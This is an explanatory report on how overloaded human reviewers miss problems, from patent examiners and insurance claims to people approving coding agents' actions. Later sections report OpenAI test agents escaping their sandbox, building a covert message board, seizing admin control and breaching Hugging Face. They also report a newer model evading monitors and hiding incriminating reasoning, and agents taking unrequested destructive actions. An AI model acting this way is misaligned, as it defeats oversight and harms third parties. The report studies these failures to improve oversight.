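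A second objection is that applications may not be assigned to examiners at random. Frakes and Wasserman treat assignment within a technical field as generally random, but Righi and Simcoe (2019) found in *Patent examiner specialization* that it is not, and that more specialised examiners grant fewer patents. This matters less when each examiner is compared with their own earlier record, unless promotion also changes the mix of applications they get. Frakes and Wasserman checked two features of the applications, whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had already filed abroad, and found little change with promotion. In 2017 comments to the Patent Office, they also warned that the effects of promotion and experience are very hard to separate, especially at the lower grades, where examiners stay only briefly.

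The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the Office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7. This figure assumes that lost time causes the whole change at promotion, so it is probably closer to an upper limit.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency has agreed to act on most applications by a deadline. It can meet the deadline by approving the drug, turning it down or asking for more evidence. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined when the FDA approved drugs and what happened to those drugs afterwards.

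Approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA requires on a label. These effects look much larger than the one in the patent study, but they are based on few cases because withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true increase could be modest or very large.

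Drugs weren't assigned to approval dates at random. Difficult applications take longer to review, so these drugs may be approved near the deadline and also have more safety problems later, even if the reviewers never rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after a missed deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult too. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The drug studies support the same conclusion as the patent study, but they are weaker evidence because they couldn't compare the same reviewer under different amounts of pressure.

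### When most warnings are false

Patent examiners know that they are short of time, but people who respond to alarms may not notice that their behaviour has changed. After many warnings that did not matter, people respond less strongly to new ones. This is called alert fatigue, and much of it comes from learning how often the warnings are true.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them.

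This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share q of alarms are true, a person who matches will make the right choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

At q = 75%, matching is right 62.5% of the time, while responding every time would be right 75% of the time. Matching is even worse when a missed alarm does far more harm than a needless response. The reviewer described earlier made 107 stops, of which seven were right. If those stops went to a second person as warnings, and that person responded to 6.5% of them without knowing which to choose, they would act on seven warnings, of which about 0.5 would be true on average, and would probably miss all the true ones.

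People usually do better than this because they have some clue about which warnings matter. But they need time to use it, and every extra warning leaves them less. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied on-screen reminders shown to primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Approval fatigue among programmers who use coding agents probably has similar causes.

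Even accurate alarms are useless if they arrive faster than people can read them. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve had closed while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant. About five hours after the first disturbance, a pipe failed and released roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

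In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official investigation report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 1997. Most of the unit's alarms had been set to high priority, so the priority labels were little help in choosing between them. HSE's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It adds that the screens gave no overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

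With 2.4 seconds per alarm, even an operator who isn't cynical about alarms can do little more than silence each one. Training operators to take every alarm seriously would not give them more time.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The American health insurer Cigna built its claims process around reviews that took almost no time. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one described clicking through 50 in ten seconds.

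Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Reviewing that many claims takes about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each it would take about 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for 29 doctors.

Cost was the reason Cigna didn't hire them. Former executives said that a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore been paying these claims without reviewing them. When it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test, and seven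 months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that PxDx did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials, but defended them as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

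Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies both that its decisions broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court threw out part of the case in March 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that three of the patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Another patient withdrew in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs.

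By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning its staff. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court for a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue on behalf of a larger group. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The litigation has not yet resolved whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as the review that state law requires.

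Cigna's doctors and the patent examiners may have erred in opposite directions, but both cases suggest that overloaded reviewers tend to choose whichever decision takes less work. An examiner short of time grants the patent because a refusal needs reasons, whereas a PxDx doctor denied the claim because approving it would have meant opening the file.

### Apache DataFusion's queue

Apache DataFusion is free software for querying large sets of data. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a "pull request", and volunteers who know the system decide whether to accept it. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026), who reviews code for the project, describes how AI-written requests arrived faster than these volunteers could review them. The project had about 300 open requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts making their first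 request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours.

Before coding agents, a contributor had to learn the programming language and the project's rules. That effort limited the number of contributions and showed reviewers that the author was serious. With an agent, a short prompt is enough, so writing a contribution takes much less work than reviewing one. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collects evidence of similar changes in 50 kinds of submission, from insurance claims to public comments on regulations. One study examined five million cover letters on a freelancing site. After applicants gained access to AI, the link between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer responded weakened by 51%.

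DataFusion's maintainers made four changes:

- People without permission to change the code directly can have only three requests open at a time, which makes them choose the ones that matter most.
- The project asks AI agents not to open requests without meaningful human oversight, and closes those that lack it more quickly.
- Maintainers close requests from prolific authors who don't answer comments, or who answer with unedited AI text.
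- Automatic tests now run on contributors' own computing allowance. Tests on the project's shared allowance had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start.

Most of these rules return some of the work to the person asking for the review. Unlike hurried reading, they let everyone see what the project has decided not to read. The project may still lose a good contribution if the contributor has reached the limit or is slow to reply, and Lamb gives no figures on how often that happens.

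The queue was still growing in December, and overload appears to have affected the reviews themselves. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve requests seemingly on the word of a coding agent alone, and that this has harmed the quality of the code. Lamb now goes through requests that others have approved and asks for changes before the project merges them. In one case the author cut a request from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, which made its effect much easier to check. Lamb describes only one project and doesn't count the faults that got through. In that project, anyone could see the backlog in the public list of open requests, but the approvals looked normal until someone read the code again.

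### Does making many decisions wear people out?

People often blame poor decisions late in the day on "decision fatigue", the idea that each choice leaves less mental energy for the next. This is a different problem from having too little time, since a patent examiner may have too few hours for even the first application of the morning, and a reviewer with plenty of time for each case may still be tired by the thirtieth.

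The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The share fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving things as they are.

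Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. About 15% of prisoners without a lawyer won parole, compared with 35% of those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

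*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) describes another problem. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for refusals. Judges who expect a long case may avoid starting it just before lunch, which leaves more refusals at the end of the session. In Glöckner's simulations, this produced a marked fall in favourable rulings even when the simulated judges never got tired. Hunger or fatigue may still have affected the real judges, but the drop from 65% to nearly zero does not measure that effect.

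The psychological theory behind decision fatigue is also poorly supported. *Ego depletion* (Baumeister and colleagues, 1998) proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource. In one experiment, people who had to resist chocolates and eat radishes gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Many later experiments seemed to confirm the idea, but large replications found little or no effect. Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran one version in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) found 0.06 in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 people. Dang and colleagues (2021) found a small effect of about 0.1. These experiments used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about the end of a ten-hour shift.

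Studies of real work disagree about decision fatigue. Linder and colleagues (2014), in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, found that the odds of a prescription for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. But doctors often run late by then, and writing a prescription can be quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one. Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no evidence of it on a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses cannot choose which call comes next, which avoids part of the problem with case order.

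Tiredness from long hours or lost sleep is a separate problem, and Mackworth found that rest helps people who watch a screen for rare signals. But an employer who blames decision fatigue may add breaks without lowering the daily quota. A patent examiner who got an extra half-hour of rest but had the same quota would have even less time for each application.

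## How carefully do people check the actions of AI agents?

A coding agent can ask for more approvals than anyone could read with care, even though its user has no daily quota like a patent examiner's. Anthropic reports that developers faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from Claude Code's permission prompts, often in the middle of other work. The prompts were the default until August 2026, when the company began using an automated classifier for most of these decisions, partly because Anthropic's own tests suggested that people were approving almost anything.

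### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent works in small steps. It might change a few lines, run the tests, read the error message and try again. In Claude Code's manual mode, steps that only read or list files usually run without approval, while most other commands wait for the user's answer. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about similar ones, approve it and switch to the classifier, or refuse.

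A user can approve a test run without thought, but other prompts require knowledge that isn't on the screen. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent searched the shared server for branches whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. To judge that command, the user would have to know which branches fitted the pattern and whether anyone still needed them. If each prompt took 30 seconds to judge, 200 prompts a day would take an hour and 40 minutes.

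Few people sit and wait for the next prompt. Before their experiment on silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they gave the agent a task, did something else and came back only to look at the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. A prompt therefore often interrupts another activity, and automation complacency usually appears when attention is divided. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

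Many users bypass permission prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, but it is hard to tell from that rate alone how carefully they read, because most of the commands were probably harmless. In March, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. The rise is also hard to interpret, because agents may have made fewer mistakes or users may have read less.

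Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they clearly don't approve everything they see. A plan is about the user's own goals, so the user probably has an opinion on it, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people miss. But it makes it less likely that users are simply satisfied with everything the agent proposes, and more likely that they barely read many permission prompts.

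### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested its classifier on the same commands.

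| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Given the sample size, the margin of error for the testers' figure is about two percentage points in either direction.

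The bigger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful, but knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The commands were also easier to recognise than many real ones. Anthropic's incident log contains actions that looked like reasonable attempts to solve the user's problem, such as searching for another password after a login failed. Even an attentive reviewer could easily miss those.

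Real cases are harder for the classifier too. In March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted during Anthropic employees' work. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who manually approves every action with care, but the August experiment suggests that few people do this.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The company benefits if customers let agents run longer without stopping. Simon Willison, a programmer who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, still found the result on people easy to believe. He was more cautious about the classifier. He pointed out that it let 11% of the commands through, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the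 classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, so readers can't calculate d′, which measures how well the testers told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than clicking at random.

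### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would have remained. An employer who breaks up long sessions could at best bring the rate back to 17%.

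Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have had longer tasks, or may have clicked through prompts quickly from the beginning.

On the other hand, approval fatigue can build up over months. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless commands at work could bring that habit to a study and be careless from the first prompt. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The experiment with paid testers gives some reason to doubt that nearly half read carefully, though it involved different people.

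About three-quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This way of saving effort works only if they read every prompt closely enough to notice those requests.

People do much better when bad requests are common and they have nothing else to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 Americans from outside the software industry approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and wrongly blocked about 6% of the actions the task needed, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Much of what they let through was one fairly innocent action, an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm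 a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. They blocked the other six actions 68% of the time. The 18 decisions took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds each.

Nothing real was at stake in Yan's simulation either, so the artificial setting is probably not the main reason Anthropic's testers did so badly. Other differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were bad, the prompts described the actions in plain language, and the participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. Comparing two such different studies can't show which of these differences mattered most.

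### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something easily undone such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database would count as a 7. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

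These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions could be quite different. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions, and that the safety system flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the classifier sessions. About six manual sessions and seven classifier sessions would then contain serious unintended harm, so the classifier would do slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, but they could easily differ, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for answers can do more in one session and so has more chances to set off a flag.

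Users also choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may be working on more sensitive systems. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run under a "don't ask again" rule, in which case nobody reviewed them. The comparison shows that serious unintended harm occurs in sessions where the user is supposed to approve the agent's actions, but not how often it occurs or how much of it a change of mode would prevent.

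### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

A person can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how this changes with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

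Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to treat every automatic approval as neglect. But interruptions would rise somewhat even without closer monitoring, because a user who approves each step can stop a bad one by answering "no", while a user who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to test before release. In other fields the shift may be slower or take a different form.

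Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. These users were clearly paying attention to whether the agent was getting the job done, but that is different from checking whether its next command is safe.

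The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. This is not a concern for most turns, since half last less than about 45 seconds and most presumably go well. Quick, permanent actions are the problem. A person watching the screen can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a database may finish before they have read it. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of agent actions through its public API were irreversible.

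The same data suggest that people are less involved in more complicated work. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

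### Do people check the finished code instead?

Careful review of the code afterwards, which might make it reasonable to skip the approval prompts, does not seem to explain why developers skip them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be chance.

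Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because some harmful actions leave no trace in it. An agent may read a file of passwords or send data to an outside service and still produce a good program. The share of developers who said they often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% to 36% depending on the type of action, with reading secret files at the lower end and using the internet or outside services at the upper end.

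Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more. For most types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the responses, mostly because people had finished the survey implausibly fast.

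Checking the code isn't reliable either. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the silent defects unfixed, usually with confidence. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.2 out of 5 before and 4.1 after. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed.

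Skill in the programming language helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which provides a second opinion only if the person understands what the agent tested and left out.

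Some programs in the experiment openly failed their tests, which seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, it fits the account of one interviewee, who began verifying things again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If the pattern holds in ordinary work, a developer who has just seen an agent make an obvious mistake will probably read the next prompt carefully, but may soon go back to clicking "yes" without reading carefully.

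## Why do reviewers see a warning and still let the activity continue?

A reviewer who notices a warning still has to decide whether it is serious enough to stop the work. To decide well, the reviewer needs a rule for when to stop, enough background to understand the warning, and the skill to judge it. The reviewer also needs authority to act and some assurance that the employer won't punish a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI saw several warnings about its AI agents, but the work continued.

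### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet and stop them from communicating with one another. Between July 11 and July 13, agents from these tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what its staff saw before and after the break-in.

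| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; testing resumed on July 7 |
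| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Someone at OpenAI saw each of these signs, so "missed" is not quite the right word.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff gave that advice on June 27, and it does not describe them as inattentive. They had investigated the alert and found its source. They may have found the source reassuring, since a test of hacking ability can be expected to set off security alarms. They may also have had no clear rule to apply. OpenAI has since started to define which model behaviours staff must escalate, which suggests that the earlier rules left this open.

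On July 5 the problem was that the leaders in charge lacked context. Responders treated the incident as a break-in and closed the weakness that the agents had used. But the leaders did not know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it again eight days earlier. The leaders also did not understand why communication between agents mattered. Within a day or so of the restart, agents had built a new message board and reached the internet again.

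The leaders may also have been looking for the wrong kind of problem. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the later attack mainly as a security issue, and concluded only afterwards that the models had turned to forbidden strategies because their tasks were hard. A security engineer who finds a hole will sensibly close it, but if the agents have a reason to keep looking for holes, somebody also has to find out what that reason is.

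Stopping the test on June 27 would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face. But that pause could have ended the same way as the one in early July, when testing resumed before the leaders understood what had happened. The decision to restart was also a control point, and whoever made it needed to know what the May team and the June responders knew.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". In the post, OpenAI also accepts that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

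### What OpenAI changed

A week earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a new procedure for serious alerts. Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where possible, its written reasoning. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

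Several other changes were still unfinished in late August:

| Change | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Round-the-clock paging for the gravest alerts | In use |
| Pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | In use, as an expectation of staff |
| Written triggers for when to escalate a model's behaviour | In development |
| Clearer rights to stop a run, or to approve its restart | In development |
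| Tools to halt a whole type of test across the company | In development |
| Automatic termination if the people paged don't respond | In development |
| Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems | Long-term goal |

On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now a test covered by the 30-minute rule should pause unless staff can show that the alert is false. This change helps most when nobody is sure what a signal means, which seems to have been the problem in June and July.

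The rule still allows a fairly slow response, given how fast the software works. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to send the alert after the monitors find something, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the activity. Until the company settles who makes the final decision, three teams may get the same alert and disagree. The research team, for instance, may have spent weeks preparing the run that the security team wants to stop.

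OpenAI says that its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because it improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. A page alone would not have been enough either, since the June 27 alert had also reached the right people. The monitors may also become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

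In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a reporting procedure, which *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. This right to appeal applies to public disclosure and doesn't give employees the power to stop a run.

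TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that another model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20, the kill switch failed, and OpenAI then paused training. Clear authority to stop a run helps little if the stop button doesn't work, a problem Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

### An oil well and unstable landings

Other industries have had longer to write rules for stopping. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for it to rise again. It rose several times, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe when it should have stayed at zero. The crew discussed the reading at length. Someone suggested a harmless explanation, called the bladder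 effect, and a check on a second pipe showed no flow, so they decided that the well had passed. It blew out that evening, and 11 workers died.

*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found that neither government regulations nor written industry protocols contained a standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. The crew noticed the abnormal reading and investigated it. But without a rule that pressure in the drill pipe means the well has failed the test, they could keep looking until they found a reading that fitted what they expected.

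A clear rule doesn't guarantee a stop either. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around for another attempt if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set height. The criteria are numerical, and the crew has full authority to apply them. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reported that crews went around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

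Most of the other 97% landed safely, which helps explain why the rule is weak. Each uneventful landing gives the crew another reason to think the limits are too strict. The Foundation recommended revising the criteria so that pilots would find them more credible, and asking managers to enforce them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could have the same problem. If most pauses prove needless, staff may start to declare alerts false on little evidence.

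### When a needless stop costs the reviewer

Even a reviewer who believes in the rule may have personal reasons to let things continue. Suppose that a warning is real with probability q. A needless pause costs the company C, and letting a real problem continue costs it L. The company should want a pause whenever

qL > (1 − q)C.

If a needless pause costs $50,000 and a real problem costs $5 million, the company should pause when the chance that the warning is real exceeds about 1%.

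The reviewer's own costs look different. A needless stop is immediately visible, and colleagues know who ordered it. A missed problem may surface much later, and may never be traced to the person who let it pass. If a needless stop costs the reviewer c, a miss costs m, and the chance of tracing the miss to the reviewer is d, stopping is in the reviewer's interest only when

qdm > (1 − q)c.

Suppose that blame for a miss is five times as bad as blame for a needless stop, but that the employer traces every needless stop and only one miss in ten. The reviewer is then better off waiting until the warning is at least 67% likely to be real. Even a careful, hardworking reviewer with formal authority to stop the activity has reason to wait, because the employer has made it the safer choice.

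Harsher punishment for misses would lower that threshold, but it would also give people a reason to hide them. Protecting people who stop in good faith reduces c instead. If an employer cut c to zero, reviewers might stop too often, because they would have no personal reason to avoid a needless stop. A rule like OpenAI's can help by making the pause an ordinary step in the procedure, so a person who pauses a run because 30 minutes have passed doesn't have to defend a judgement that something was wrong.

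Managers can undo such protection informally, as some did in Poland when they discouraged job-centre advisers from overriding the sorting algorithm. One way to test whether staff really have the authority to stop an activity is to check what happened to the last person who stopped one needlessly.

### Losing the skill to step in

Reviewers also need to know enough to judge the work, and automation can take away the practice that keeps this knowledge fresh. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave that operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, usually when the process is hardest to control.

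Bainbridge explained several ways in which this arrangement undermines the operator:

- Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator makes a few small corrections and the process settles, while someone out of practice tends to overcorrect and set it swinging.
- Knowledge fades too. People recall what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the result.
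- An operator who has only been watching lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In an emergency, nobody has that time.
- The automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing wrong until it can no longer cope.

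Early automated plants also had the advantage of operators who had learned the work by hand. Later generations of operators would not have that experience. Something similar could happen in software if new programmers spend most of their time approving an agent's code and little time writing their own.

She proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, train on simulators. She recognised that simulator training is limited because nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An employer who bought such a system to save on labour may therefore still have to spend heavily on training.

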